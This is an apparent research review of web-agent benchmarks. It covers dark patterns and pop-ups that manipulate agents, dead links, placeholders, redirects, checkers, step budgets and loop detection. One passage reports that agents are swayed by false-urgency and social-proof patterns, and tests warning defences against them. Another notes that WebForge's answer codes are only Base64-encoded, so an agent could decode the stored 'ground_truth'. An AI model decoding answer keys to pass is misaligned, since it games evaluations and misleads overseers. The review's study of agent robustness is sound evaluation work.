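| People | 100% | 81.0% | 31.0% | 33.4% |

The agents completed almost every task on the control pages, which lacked the pattern, so the pattern caused nearly all of the drop in success on the generated pages.

Obstruction was the most effective category against agents, working in 86% to 100% of runs, compared with 44% for people. The gap was wider for social proof, which worked on agents in 60% to 94% of runs and on people in 18%. Sneaking was the exception, working on people in 54.5% of runs and on o3 in only 50.0%.

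These rates don't estimate how often agents fall for dark patterns across the web. The researchers picked pages that had a pattern, and when they generated pages, they used an agent's attempts as feedback to make the patterns more effective.

### Are stronger models easier to manipulate?

Larger models triggered more patterns. The patterns' effectiveness against Qwen2.5-VL rose from 38.5% with 3 billion parameters to 73.7% with 72 billion. Their effectiveness against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 37.6% to 71.2% as its reasoning allowance grew from 256 to 16,384 tokens. Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable.

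In one example, the task was to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" before it was gone. With the small allowance, Gemini closed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought another model. With the large allowance, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of quality and bought Air Fryer B. Closing the pop-up dealt with the blocking and the added step, but the message still influenced the agent's choice.

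But the rise could also have the same cause as SeeClick's low distraction rate. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.7% of tasks and triggered 38.5% of patterns, so it did neither in at least 49.8% of its runs. An agent that gets stuck early never reaches a pre-ticked box at the checkout. UI-TARS-1.5-7B triggered 23.3% of patterns, fewer than people did, but it also completed 16.7% of tasks. Control-page scores for every model size would help to distinguish resistance to the patterns from inability to do the tasks.

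### Warning the agent

Cuvin and colleagues tried two defences on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the two Gemini models. The first added definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agent's instructions. The second used another model, called a guardrail model, to spot the pattern and warn the agent about it. Average success rose from 23.4% with no defence to 42.6% with the added instructions and 58.3% with the guardrail model, still well below the 81.0% that people achieved without any warning.

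The guardrail result is also a best case, because the researchers always gave the agent the right warning, as if detection were perfect. A real detector would miss some patterns and raise false alarms. False alarms could be harmful, since several of the warnings are instructions to pick any other item that doesn't carry the pattern. If the lamp shop truthfully says that only two of Lamp C are left, an agent with that warning might reject the only lamp that fits the task.

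### Why a failure needs a matched clean page

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks in a shop with a newsletter pop-up. When the tester removes the pop-up and reruns the same tasks, the agent passes 80. The agent fails 20 tasks even without the pop-up, so the pop-up's net effect is a loss of 20 percentage points rather than 40.

Comparing the runs task by task gives more detail:

| | Passes with the pop-up | Fails with the pop-up |
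|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the clean page** | 56 | 24 |
| **Fails on the clean page** | 4 | 16 |

With the pop-up, the agent failed 24 tasks that it had completed on the clean page and completed four that it had failed. The pop-up is unlikely to have helped with those four, so they probably reflect chance, since an agent may act differently on each attempt. If so, chance must also account for some of the 24 failures. Running the tasks twice on the clean page would show how many results change without a pop-up.

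The same pattern appears in real data. Yin and colleagues' test covers many kinds of change besides pop-ups. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 72.1% of its 519 tasks on clean sites and 44.5% on altered ones. Of the tasks it passed on clean sites, it failed 41.7%, or about 156, on the altered sites, and passed the other 218. Its total on the altered sites was about 231, so it passed roughly 13 tasks only there.

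Clean scores are also needed to compare agents fairly. GPT-5.4 passed 61.3% of the clean tasks when it read pages as text and 10.2% when it worked from screenshots alone. On the altered sites, its score fell by 26.2 points with text and 4.6 points with screenshots. It lost a little over 40% of its successes in both formats, so the smaller point drop with screenshots doesn't show that it was more robust.

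The two pages must have the same task, data, step budget and checker for the comparison to work. A third version can separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of the pop-up's content. Suppose the agent passes 80 tasks on the clean page, 72 with a pop-up that contains only a greeting and a close button, and 60 with one that promotes another product. The blocked page and the added step account for eight of the 20 lost tasks, and the promotion accounts for the other 12.

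### Pop-ups on their own in 2026

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 149 tasks on ten generated sites, first without disturbances and then with one type at a time. In the pop-up version, windows with varying messages and controls appear during the task, and the agent must deal with them before continuing. The agents receive screenshots and the page's code, and have up to 100 steps.

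The scores below, from April 2026, are the share of checkpoints passed. Checkpoints are milestones within a task, such as reaching a certain page, so the scores don't show how many tasks were completed.

| Model | Checkpoints, clean | Checkpoints, pop-ups | Steps, clean | Steps, pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 50.3% | 48.6 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3% | 49.0% | 49.5 | 67.1 |
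| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5% | 45.2% | 64.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% | 39.8% | 66.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 42.3% | 66.2 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7% | 40.9% | 60.0 | 68.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7% | 38.0% | 61.0 | 66.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 38.5% | 79.8 | 85.8 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 7.0 | 9.7 |

Pop-ups lowered every model's score, by 10.9 points on average. GPT-5.2 lost the most, at 15.7 points. The agents missed 57% of checkpoints on pages with pop-ups and 46% on clean pages, so pop-ups account for only some of the misses.

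With interruptions, people needed 2.7 extra steps per task, and the agents used an average of 11.4 extra. This doesn't prove that agents are four times worse at closing pop-ups, because their runs without interruptions were already about nine times as long as people's, which may have given the pop-ups more chances to appear.

The average score was 43% with pop-ups, slightly lower than the 46% on a version of the sites where clicks and text entry randomly failed 35% of the time. But Bai and colleagues can adjust how often each fault occurs, so the ranking depends on the settings they chose. The results also show that access to the page's code doesn't make pop-ups harmless over a full run, even if it helps an agent ignore what they advertise.

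### Decoy buttons and hidden overlays

There is much less evidence on misleading controls. One of Bai and colleagues' other versions adds hidden or decoy elements to the page's code, alters the labels in the code and breaks up text. It lowered the average score by only about four points, and it is unknown how much of that loss the decoys caused.

PrimBench, whose software is called WebStress (unrelated to StressWeb), has the more precise tools. It can copy a working button, remove the code that makes the copy respond, and place the copy next to the original. It can also add a false alert at the top of the page, the pop-up with tiny buttons, or the nearly invisible overlay. A designer can add any one of these to a task without changing anything else.

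These tools have had little use so far. Of the 963 planted changes in Yin and colleagues' test, only ten are interrupting pop-ups, four are false banners, three are overlays and one is a decoy control. About 40% of the altered tasks combine changes of different types, such as a misleading page and a failed request to the server. Because at most three tasks contain overlays, the result of a single run would change an agent's pass rate on overlays by at least 33 percentage points.

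## What happens when a click leads to a dead link, placeholder or redirect

When an agent clicks a link to a page that nobody built, the site's response can affect what the agent does next and sometimes its score. Yuan and colleagues describe one example, a wedding-venue site from their WebForge benchmark (April 2026), in enough detail to follow click by click.

### From four dead buttons to one shared page

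The user wants to hold a wedding for 80 guests at Grand Estate Gardens in May 2026. The date must fall in one of the two cheapest price bands and in the week when the white roses are in full bloom, on a Saturday if possible. The agent has to read the price bands and the bloom week off charts, book with premium catering, and report the confirmation code and total cost. The only date that fits is May 16, at $11,440.

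The site's search page lists five venues. The AI agent that built the first version made eight pages: a home page, the search results and six pages for Grand Estate Gardens. The "View Details" buttons for the other four venues were dead, and so were menu links such as Blog and About Us, even though the building stage was supposed to link every navigation element to a real page.

A second AI agent then repaired the site and added ten pages, for a total of 18. Most of the new pages are for links in the menu and footer, such as a blog, a login page and a privacy policy. One is a placeholder that the other four venues share. It shows the notice "Content Unavailable", two buttons ("Contact Support" and "Back to Search") and a section called "Similar Venues You Might Like".

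The repair also removed a worse dead end, a native browser dialog that appeared when an agent left the contact name empty. Such a dialog freezes the page until someone closes it, which many automation tools can't do, so one empty field could end the run. The repaired form shows the error message under the field instead.

### Five responses to the same wrong click

Suppose an agent on the results page clicks "View Details" for one of the other four venues. The table compares five ways the site could respond. "Extra actions" is the minimum number of additional actions, including the wrong click, that this agent needs compared with one that clicked Grand Estate Gardens first.

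| Response | What the agent observes | Extra actions | What it may wrongly infer | How the score can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | The same list | 1 | The click missed, or the page is still loading | Repeated clicks can use up the budget |
| Error page | "Page not found" or a browser error | 2 | The whole site is down | The agent may give up on a task it could finish |
| Placeholder | A normal page without the venue's details | 2 | The venue is fully booked | It can rise if the placeholder gives away the target, or fall if its links start a new detour |
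| Redirect | A different page, often with no explanation | 0 to 3 | This is the page it asked for | It depends on the destination, and an undeserved pass is possible |
| Full page | Details of the wrong venue | 2 | This is the right venue | A careless agent can book the wrong venue |

The direct costs are all small. What matters much more is whether the agent understands what happened.

Few agents are likely to make the wrong click in this task, because the instruction names the venue and the site lists it first. The site's response to a wrong click would matter more if the agent had to compare the venues to find the right one.

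### When nothing happens

After clicking a dead button, an agent can try again or move on. Trying again is often sensible, since clicks on working buttons sometimes fail too. In the version of Bai and colleagues' sites where 35% of actions failed at random, people still completed everything, in 10.3 steps instead of 7.0. If they had simply repeated each failed action until it worked, they would have needed about

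$$\frac{7.0}{1-0.35}\approx 10.8$$

steps, so they seem to have done little more than retry. But a button with that failure rate fails three times in a row only about 4% of the time ($0.35^3$). After three clicks with no result, the agent should start to suspect that the button is dead.

Agents often keep clicking for longer than that. *BrowserForge* (2026) analyzed 100 runs by a small web agent and found that in 29 of them the agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same. It attributes these loops to the agent aiming at the wrong place and then not noticing that the click had no effect, so the buttons weren't necessarily dead.

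In another of Bai and colleagues' versions, which is closer to a dead button, some controls respond only to a double-click. A single click just selects them, so slowly repeating it never works. Without a written hint about this, the eight models passed an average of 26% of checkpoints, compared with 54% on the clean sites and 46% with random failures. Their runs lasted about 91 of the 100 steps allowed, while people again completed everything, in 7.7 steps. However, these controls were part of the tasks. A dead button for a venue unrelated to the task should lower scores less, because the agent can ignore it.

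The opposite mistake is to assume that the click worked. *AndroidReality* (2026), a test of phone agents, describes runs in which the phone dropped an action and the agent carried on as if the action had succeeded. On the wedding site, an agent that made this mistake might look for a venue's pricing tab while still on the results page.

### Error pages and giving up

An error page at least makes it clear that the click registered. The risk is that the agent takes one missing page as a sign that the whole task is impossible. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, intercepted the traffic between agents and websites on three benchmarks and replaced some responses with errors. The agents all ran on GPT-4o, an old model by now. These are the results for server errors:

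| Benchmark | Success, no fault | Success, server error | Steps, no fault | Steps, server error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 5.3% | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| REAL | 17.0% | 7.1% | 18.6 | 12.8 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 30.0% | 17.1 | 19.4 |

On WebArena, the average run ended after only three steps, which suggests that the agents gave up and declared the task infeasible. Kara and colleagues report that agents did this immediately when they faced a similar fault, a network error.

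The WebVoyager agent lost the smallest share of its successes, probably because its software sends it to Google after an error, where it can continue the task. A "Back to Search" button offers similar help on a site with no connection to the live web.

Kara and colleagues also told the agents to refresh the page after an error. With server errors on WebArena, this raised success from 5.3% to 9.0%. With network errors on REAL, it lengthened the average run from 6.3 steps to 19.0, and success went from 4.5% to 3.6%, a difference of about one task. Refreshing can help when an error is temporary, but not when the page never existed.

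Some agents identify the problem correctly and still repeat the action. In a trace from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), an agent on a shopping site tried to open a home page and got a browser error. It reasoned that the server might be down or the address might be wrong, but it requested the same address again, got the same error, and requested it a third time.

Agents take more steps after an error when they need the missing page. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a link to a page and a question about it, then blocked the page. Without a block, the tasks typically took 3 to 5 steps. When a legitimate substitute existed elsewhere, such as an archived copy, models averaged between 7 and 26 steps, although a route to a substitute took only 4.2 steps on average. When there was no substitute, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged more than 37 steps, while Claude Haiku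 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol stopped within 10. These figures pool nine kinds of barrier, including login walls and CAPTCHAs, so they don't isolate the effect of dead links. But they do suggest that some newer models persist for too long, which is the opposite of GPT-4o's problem.

### Do placeholders help?

Yuan and colleagues argue that the placeholder keeps agents from running into broken navigation and guides them back to a productive path. This is plausible. The page loads, which shows that the click worked, and it includes a notice that the content is missing and an obvious way back.

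Zhang and colleagues treat placeholder content as a defect in itself. They classify it as a semantic defect, along with invalid data, and classify broken links and unreachable pages as structural defects. By that standard, the repair replaced a structural defect with a semantic one.

The most serious drawback is that a placeholder can reveal which item is real. That doesn't help the agent here, because the task names the venue. But suppose the user had asked for whichever of the five venues has white roses in bloom in mid-May. If all five had full pages, an agent that opened one at random and booked it without reading anything would be right 20% of the time. If four were placeholders with no booking form, the same agent would have to keep trying venues until it reached the one full page, so it would always book the right one.

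With $k$ decoys, placeholders raise this careless agent's chance of choosing correctly from $1/(k+1)$ to 1. It opens $k/2$ wrong pages on average, as many as an agent that reads every page carefully, so you couldn't tell the two apart by counting steps either.

The placeholder's other links can also start new detours. An agent that clicks "Contact Support" might end up writing a message about a missing page it never needed. The "Similar Venues" section could be worse, because the links to the other four venues all lead to the same placeholder. If the section suggests one of them, clicking it returns the agent to the page it was already on, which looks to the agent just like a dead button. Removing everything except "Back to Search" would avoid both problems.

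An agent might also reasonably read "Content Unavailable" to mean that the venue has no free dates, because the booking form displays "Unavailable/Unknown" as the rental price when it can't process a date.

Giving every venue full pages would remove the hint. Grand Estate Gardens had six pages of its own in the first version, so doing the same for the other four venues would take 24 more, although they could all use one template. The website-generation prompt in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) similarly forbids dead links and visible buttons that do nothing, and ends by telling the model to find and build anything unfinished.

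A compromise that takes less work would be to give each of the other venues a single page with a real reason to reject it, such as a limit of 60 guests. The agent would then have to read the page to rule the venue out.

No experiment found so far isolates the effect of placeholder pages on agents' scores. In the closest comparison, Yuan and colleagues removed the whole repair stage, but that stage also adds pop-ups and fixes the dialogs, and they measured only whether the finished tasks could be solved. A direct test would put each of the five responses behind the same buttons and use tasks that give agents a reason to click them.

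### A search that always finds five venues

The repair stage changed the site's search in a similar way. If a query doesn't match the target venue, the site now lists all five venues instead of showing an empty page or an error. An agent that misspells "Grand Estate Gardens" or types something irrelevant can therefore still reach the right page in one click.

But this means the site no longer tests whether an agent can search. A meaningless query returns the same list as a sensible one, with the target at the top. Agents tend to favour the first item anyway, so one that ignored the names and clicked the top result would still find the target.

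The list can also mislead an agent. An agent that searches for a lakeside barn and gets five venues may assume that all five are lakeside barns. If it then tries different wording and sees the same five, it may conclude either that these are the best matches or that the search is broken. And if the task asked whether the site offers a certain venue, the agent would never see an empty results page, which would be the clearest evidence that it doesn't.

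A message such as "No exact match, showing all venues" would fix most of this. The agent could still recover easily, and the page would show that its query had failed.

### Where a redirect leads

A redirect's effect depends on where it sends the agent. If a click on one of the other four venues led to the home page, the agent would lose its search results. It would have to type the query and press "Search" again, making three extra actions including the wrong click. Using the browser's back button instead might save one action. But if a script on the missing venue's page performs the redirect, going back can reload that page and send the agent to the home page again.

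A redirect to the search results sets the agent back much less, by only the wrong click. But like the lamp shop's repairs link, it can look like a dead button, so the agent may click again. A short message saying that the venue has no page would prevent this.

If the link for a wrong venue redirects to the target, the agent lands on the page for Grand Estate Gardens with no extra actions. It would then pass a test that only required opening that page, despite having chosen the wrong venue. The WebForge task also requires the agent to complete the booking, so the redirect would only save it some effort.

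Wherever a redirect leads, the agent has to check whether the page it reached is the one it wanted.

### Error pages that look normal

Every response from a web server carries a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a page the server couldn't find. Some servers return 200 even for pages that don't exist. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how common this is by requesting random, made-up addresses in October 2026. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned 200.

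An automatic labeller classed 98 of the 172 misleading responses as error pages or substitutes for the requested page, 32 as page frames with no main content, and 28 as ordinary content. Those 28 were home pages or listings, which look like any other page even at a made-up address. Only 42 of the 172 redirected to the site's home page.

The false status code mainly affects software that checks links automatically. A web agent usually sees the page and not the code, so it can still read a "not found" message. Pages that look like ordinary content are a bigger problem, because nothing on them shows that they are the wrong page. A human reviewer who checked 60 of the study's pages also missed some of these, and two of the reviewer's initial errors came from overlooking a redirect to an unrelated site.

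Anyone who mistakes a substitute page for the real one may conclude that the information doesn't exist. Zhang rechecked web pages that had once supported claims in a set of expert-reviewed answers. When Zhang treated every response with a 200 code as the original page, 21.9% seemed to no longer support their claim. Setting aside error pages, blocks and other unusable responses reduced the figure to 5.8%. On the wedding site, an agent asked whether a venue has parking could make the same mistake and answer no because the placeholder doesn't mention parking.

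Three checks catch most unusable pages. They flag a page if it has fewer than 930 characters of text, if it resembles what the site returns for a made-up address, or if the request was redirected to the home page. Together they caught 86% of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. They caught 79% of the unusable responses when made-up addresses, which are easier to detect, were excluded.

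These checks could easily miss WebForge's placeholder. It isn't a redirect, and its menu, footer and suggested venues may make it long enough to pass the length check. WebForge's sites are plain files with no server, so a made-up address would normally produce a browser error rather than the placeholder. Opening all five venue links and comparing the results would be simpler, since four lead to the same page.

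### Checkers that compare addresses

Redirects matter most when success depends on where the agent ended up. According to *WebChoreArena* (2025), one of WebArena's three original checks compares the final address in the browser with a reference address.

The check can reject a correct run because the same page may have several addresses. *AgentOccam* (2024) describes a WebArena shopping task whose checker accepted only the address ending in "electronics/headphones.html". The site displayed identical content at "electronics.html?cat=60", but an agent that finished there failed. An agent that requested the accepted address would also fail if the site redirected it to the other one. The reference address may also need correcting. *Surfer 2* (2025) changed the sort setting in one task's address from "created_asc" to "created_date".

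An address check can also pass a run that should fail. *WebArena Verified*, a corrected version of the benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, describes an agent that reaches the right page but never retrieves the information it was asked to find. The original test passes the agent for being on the right page, while the corrected one also requires it to have treated the task as a request for information. A redirect to the target page can lead to the same undeserved pass, even if the agent didn't choose the right link.

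The agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) can get the information it needs without opening the target page in a browser, so its final address doesn't show whether it succeeded. The researchers therefore couldn't use the address check for it.

ServiceNow replaced checks on the page with checks on recorded network traffic. This should help with server-side redirects, because the record can include both the address the agent requested and the one it reached. A checker could then distinguish an agent that chose the target from one that reached it by accident, if its rules cover both addresses.

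According to the abstract of *WebArena Verified*, the corrections reduced the checker's false negatives by about 11% for the one agent tested. The corrections also covered ambiguous instructions and text matching, so the share of the reduction due to address fixes is unknown.

### Bookings that only look successful

WebForge also has a kind of dead end that looks like the finish line. If the agent makes a wrong booking, the site still confirms it and returns a code in the usual format. Only one code is correct:

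| Booking | Code returned |
|---|---|
| May 16, 80 guests, premium catering | GEG-2026-05841 |
| May 15, 17, 18 or 19 | GEG-2026-05842 |
| Wrong catering | GEG-2026-05991 |
| Wrong number of guests | GEG-2026-05118 |
| Any other date | GEG-2026-05294 |

An agent that overlooks the request for a Saturday and books Friday, May 15, gets a code that differs from the right one by one digit. The total is still correct because all five suitable dates fall in the same price band. The original plan for the task would have given this booking 75% of the credit, but the finished test marks it wrong.

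The site doesn't tell the agent when a booking is wrong because that would help it cheat. If the site rejected every wrong booking, an agent could skip the charts and try each date in May until one went through, which would take at most 31 attempts. Because the site instead returns a false code for each wrong booking, an agent that tries every date can't tell which code is right.

This is also fairly realistic, since a real venue would confirm a Friday wedding without knowing that the couple wanted a Saturday. The agent's last good chance to catch the mistake is the review page, where it can compare the date, guests and catering with the user's request before it confirms.

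Each false code helps the designers identify a likely mistake. AgentHeal similarly gives look-alike pages and other versions of a document different answers from the original, so the agent's answer shows which source it used.

The codes don't fully identify an agent's mistakes, though. The last code covers both a date that is too expensive and a date when the roses aren't in bloom, so it doesn't show which chart the agent misread. An agent that gets both the catering and the guest count wrong receives only one code, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain which mistake determines it. They also don't report how often agents received each code.

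An agent can also receive a code for a reasoning error when the form caused the problem. When Yuan and colleagues replayed the solution, the form changed the correct date to "0516-02-02" and the venue's price to $0. The replaying agent noticed and fixed the date. If it had confirmed the booking without fixing the date, it would presumably have received the code for a wrong date, even though it had read both charts correctly.

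The method also depends on the agent not finding the codes in the site's files. Yuan and colleagues describe the codes as encrypted, but they are encoded in Base64, which anyone can reverse without a key. An agent that opened the data file could decode the right answer, which is stored under the label "ground_truth".

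## How detours use up the step budget

A detour makes a run fail only if the budget has no room for it. If a task needs $N$ steps, the agent wastes $W$ more and the test allows $B$, the agent can finish only if

$$N+W\le B.$$

In WebForge's wedding-venue task, the AI agent that replayed the solution for Yuan and colleagues took 24 steps, which leaves 26 under a cap of 50. Opening a wrong page and going back takes two steps, so the agent could have made 13 such detours and still passed, but not 14. Clicking a dead button 27 times would also leave too few steps to finish, even if the agent never opened a wrong page.

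The 24 steps already include 13 wasted ones. A pop-up appeared during the first search, and the agent used two steps to close it and search again. It lost ten more to the faulty date field, reaching the review page with the wrong date at step 12 and returning with the right one at step 22. It also had to click the final button a second time. Without these problems it would have needed only 11 steps. None of the 13 wasted steps went on looking for information, because this agent had been given the written solution.

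### What WebForge's cap of 50 limits

The table shows the average number of turns and actions per task for some of Yuan and colleagues' models (April 2026). A turn is one exchange with the model, so it corresponds to a step. Level 3 tasks are the hardest, and many need six or more page changes. Yuan and colleagues say that each task allows "up to 50 browser actions", but two of their averages are above 50, which would be impossible if that were the limit.

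| Model | Level 1, turns / actions | Level 2, turns / actions | Level 3, turns / actions | Level 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.9 / 12.2 | 13.8 / 21.6 | 26.9 / 44.6 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0 / 12.3 | 18.7 / 20.7 | 33.8 / 37.4 | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 / 12.3 | 13.1 / 19.3 | 25.3 / 39.1 | 44.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.3 / 11.1 | 21.1 / 19.8 | 36.2 / 34.6 | 39.2% |
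| GPT-5.2 | 8.8 / 8.5 | 15.6 / 16.1 | 26.1 / 27.7 | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no screenshots | 10.6 / 16.8 | 21.6 / 33.9 | 33.7 / 57.7 | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no screenshots | 10.5 / 15.4 | 29.8 / 47.1 | 41.4 / 65.5 | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 34.3 / 6.9 | 43.2 / 6.8 | 46.8 / 8.0 | 2.4% |

A model can request several actions in one turn, such as filling in two fields and clicking a button. The cap very probably limits turns rather than individual actions, since no model averages more than 46.8 turns. The replay also supports this reading. Its 24 steps describe nearly 50 separate clicks, scrolls and entries, so the agent would have almost reached the cap if each of those had counted.

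The same number of turns allows some models more actions than others. At its level 3 rate, Gemini 3 Pro would fit about 83 actions into 50 turns, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fit about 55. Qwen3-Omni would fit fewer than nine, because it spends most of its turns looking at the page without acting. If the cap is 50 turns, its average of 46.8 means at least two-thirds of its level 3 runs lasted 40 turns or more.

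Agents can take more steps when they are missing information. Without screenshots, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 16 more turns on level 3 tasks, and its accuracy fell by almost half. The turn averages include both passes and failures, so they don't show how many runs hit the step cap.

Later steps also tend to use more tokens (fragments of words) than early ones, because the model usually rereads the history of the run. Gemini 3 Pro read about 17,000 tokens per turn on level 1 tasks and about 39,000 on level 3 tasks.

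### How loops start

Many loops begin with an action that changes nothing the agent can see. Sometimes the browser never receives the action. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) describes an agent that correctly reasoned that it should scroll but wrote the command in the wrong format, so the software did nothing. Because the page stayed the same, the agent had reason to request the same scroll again. In the same study, 21% of the standard WebArena agent's actions were repeats. At that rate, a 50-step run would lose about ten steps to repetition.

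Other loops begin when the agent loses track of which pages it has visited. It opens a page, finds nothing useful, goes back, and then opens the same page because the link still looks promising. *WebSight* (2025) describes a vision-based agent that answered 35 tasks, 34 of them correctly. It gave no answer on another 15, and every one of those runs contained an endless loop. The developers attributed seven of these failures to the part that picks the next action, five to the planner and three to the part that clicks.

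An agent can also forget or dismiss evidence. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) describes an agent that looked for people's roles at an academic journal. It found relevant roles several times, under the name of a closely related publication, but kept searching for the exact phrase "VLDB Journal editorial board". After 14 rounds, it reported that it had not found the information.

The third cause is having no other plan. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which tested agents with general software tools, describes a model that decided to give up, then got stuck restating that decision and was still doing so at turn 71.

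The wedding-site agent nearly had the same problem. It entered the date in one format, then another, then the first again. It got past this by clicking on another field after typing, which made the form update.

A loop can also change the page every time. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), an agent had to cut a product's price by 10%. It worked out the right price and typed it in, but instead of saving, it kept cutting the price until step 30. Each action worked, so an agent or program that only looked for unchanged pages would have missed the loop.

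### Going back, taking notes and searching over branches

Going back is a normal part of searching. In the lamp shop, a careful agent has to do it in two out of three runs. *WebOperator* (2025) describes an agent that treats a task as a tree of possible actions and returns to an earlier branch when the current one looks bad. About 40% of the WebArena tasks it solved needed at least one return, but fewer than 3% needed five or more. A budget with room for a few returns would therefore cover nearly all of its successes.

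Returning to an earlier page doesn't always restore the earlier state. If the agent has placed an order, the back button won't cancel it. Before performing an action, WebOperator flags it if it might change stored data, then checks afterwards whether it did. If something has changed permanently, WebOperator starts a new search tree from the current state.

Going back also helps little if the agent then makes the same choice again. *WebRollback* (2025) gives the agent a separate procedure for getting unstuck. A model reads the whole trajectory, picks the step to return to, and summarizes what the agent learned from the abandoned branch. Returning directly to a step five pages back can also save steps, since pressing the back button five times would normally use five.

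Notes can help even when the agent never returns to an earlier page. *WebWalker* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 680 questions whose answers lie several clicks deep in a website. One model clicked up to 15 links, while a second read each page, noted anything relevant and decided when there was enough to answer. Compared with a single agent that kept everything in one long history, this arrangement raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 33.8% to 37.5% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 22.4% to 27.5%. Qwen-Plus gained less than one point. Newer models may handle long histories better.

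An agent can also avoid some detours by checking links before it follows them. *BaRA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that collects pages from a website with a budget of 50 page visits. It keeps a list of pages it has seen, takes links only from the page's code so that it can't invent any, and tests each link before adding it to the queue. On 50 real websites, 99.6% of the links it found worked, compared with 94.0% for Browser-use, a general-purpose browser agent. But the agent filters its links with the same test used to score them, so a score close to 100% is almost guaranteed.

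Their agent visits pages in breadth-first order, finishing each level of the site before starting the next. This keeps it from getting lost down one branch but would be a poor way to reach a single distant page. The agent follows up to five links from each page. If every page offers five new ones, the home page and the next two levels contain $1+5+25=31$ pages. The remaining visits cover only 19 of the 125 pages on the level after that.

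### Detecting a loop

Test software can look for loops while a run is going on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common safeguards: a limit on the total number of steps, a check for repeated actions, and a check for whether anything has changed recently. Its formal rule reports a loop at step $t$ if the agent has taken the same action twice within a window of $m$ steps:

$$\text{there are } i<j\le t \text{ such that } a_i=a_j \text{ and } j-i\le m.$$

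This rule would stop a careful agent in the lamp shop. If the agent opens Lamp A, goes back, opens Lamp B and goes back again, it has gone back twice within three steps. Comparing the page as well as the action solves this, because the agent went back from a different page each time.

The table applies three rules to some typical behaviour. The first rule is the definition of repetitive action in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, which found repetitive action in 12.4% of one model's runs.

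| Behaviour | Same action three times in a row | Same action twice within five steps | Same action on the same page three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking a dead button three times | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Opening Lamp A and going back, three times | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Opening each lamp once, going back in between | Correctly ignored | False alarm | Correctly ignored |
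| Scrolling down a long list | False alarm | False alarm | Correctly ignored if the agent's view changes |
| Typing in lower and lower prices | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The third rule works best, but it can fail if something irrelevant on the page keeps changing, such as a rotating advertisement. None of the rules detects the price cuts. To detect them, the software would need the correct price, or the agent would have to compare the form with its instructions.

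The agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* stop if they repeat an action more than three times on the same page. This saves money and is unlikely to cut off an agent that only needed one more try, since a working button rarely fails that many times in a row. But the run still fails. A message telling the agent that its last few clicks had no effect could turn some of these runs into passes, although it would also do part of the agent's job.

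### What happens when the budget runs out

A run that ends at the step limit may have been hopeless, close to finished or already complete. Most web benchmarks count all three as failures.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases more carefully for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test in which agents work by typing commands instead of browsing. The test limits time rather than steps, but the same problem arises. The paper sorts runs into passes, wrong answers from agents that finished, and timeouts. Timeouts make up more than half of all failures, but their share varies widely with the harness, the software around the model. It ranges from 18% of failures with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

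The test also grades the work that timed-out agents leave behind, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts pass. In those runs, the agent had done good enough work but hadn't stopped. A test should therefore record separately whether a run timed out and whether it failed. The breakdown excludes runs that broke for technical reasons, about 27% of the original total.

Buchanan and colleagues then gave some of the agents up to 32 times the normal time. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. With the longer limit, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-5.4 mini, which suggests that most of the gap came from speed rather than ability.

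At the longest time limit, few runs timed out except those of small Qwen models, so most of the remaining failures were tasks the agents could not solve in that setup. The small open models solved many more tasks as the limit increased, but levelled off well below the best agents.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on websites. Accuracy rose as they increased the limit from 5 clicks to 25. However, their smaller models often stopped after a few clicks whether or not they had found anything relevant, and a larger limit couldn't help in those cases.

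If agents don't know their step budget, a designer can use one set of runs with a limit of 100 steps to work out how many would have passed with 25, 50 or 75, as long as the test records the step at which each agent finished. An agent that knows it has only 25 steps might behave differently, in which case each limit needs its own runs.

### Agents with and without directions

If agents waste steps because they can't find the right page, telling them where it is should free up some of the budget. *WebSP-Eval* (Viswanathan Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 tasks, such as turning off marketing cookies or making a profile private, on 28 live websites. Each agent tried every task twice, once with directions to the right settings page and once without.

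A run ended after 20 steps, not counting scrolling and waiting, or after ten minutes. The reference paths average 5.16 steps, counted the same way, which leaves room for seven two-step detours. The longest path has 13 steps and leaves room for three.

Three AI models graded the runs by majority vote, and any run that reached a limit failed automatically. These are the results, out of 200:

| Model | Passed, with directions | Passed, without | Reached a limit, with directions | Reached a limit, without |
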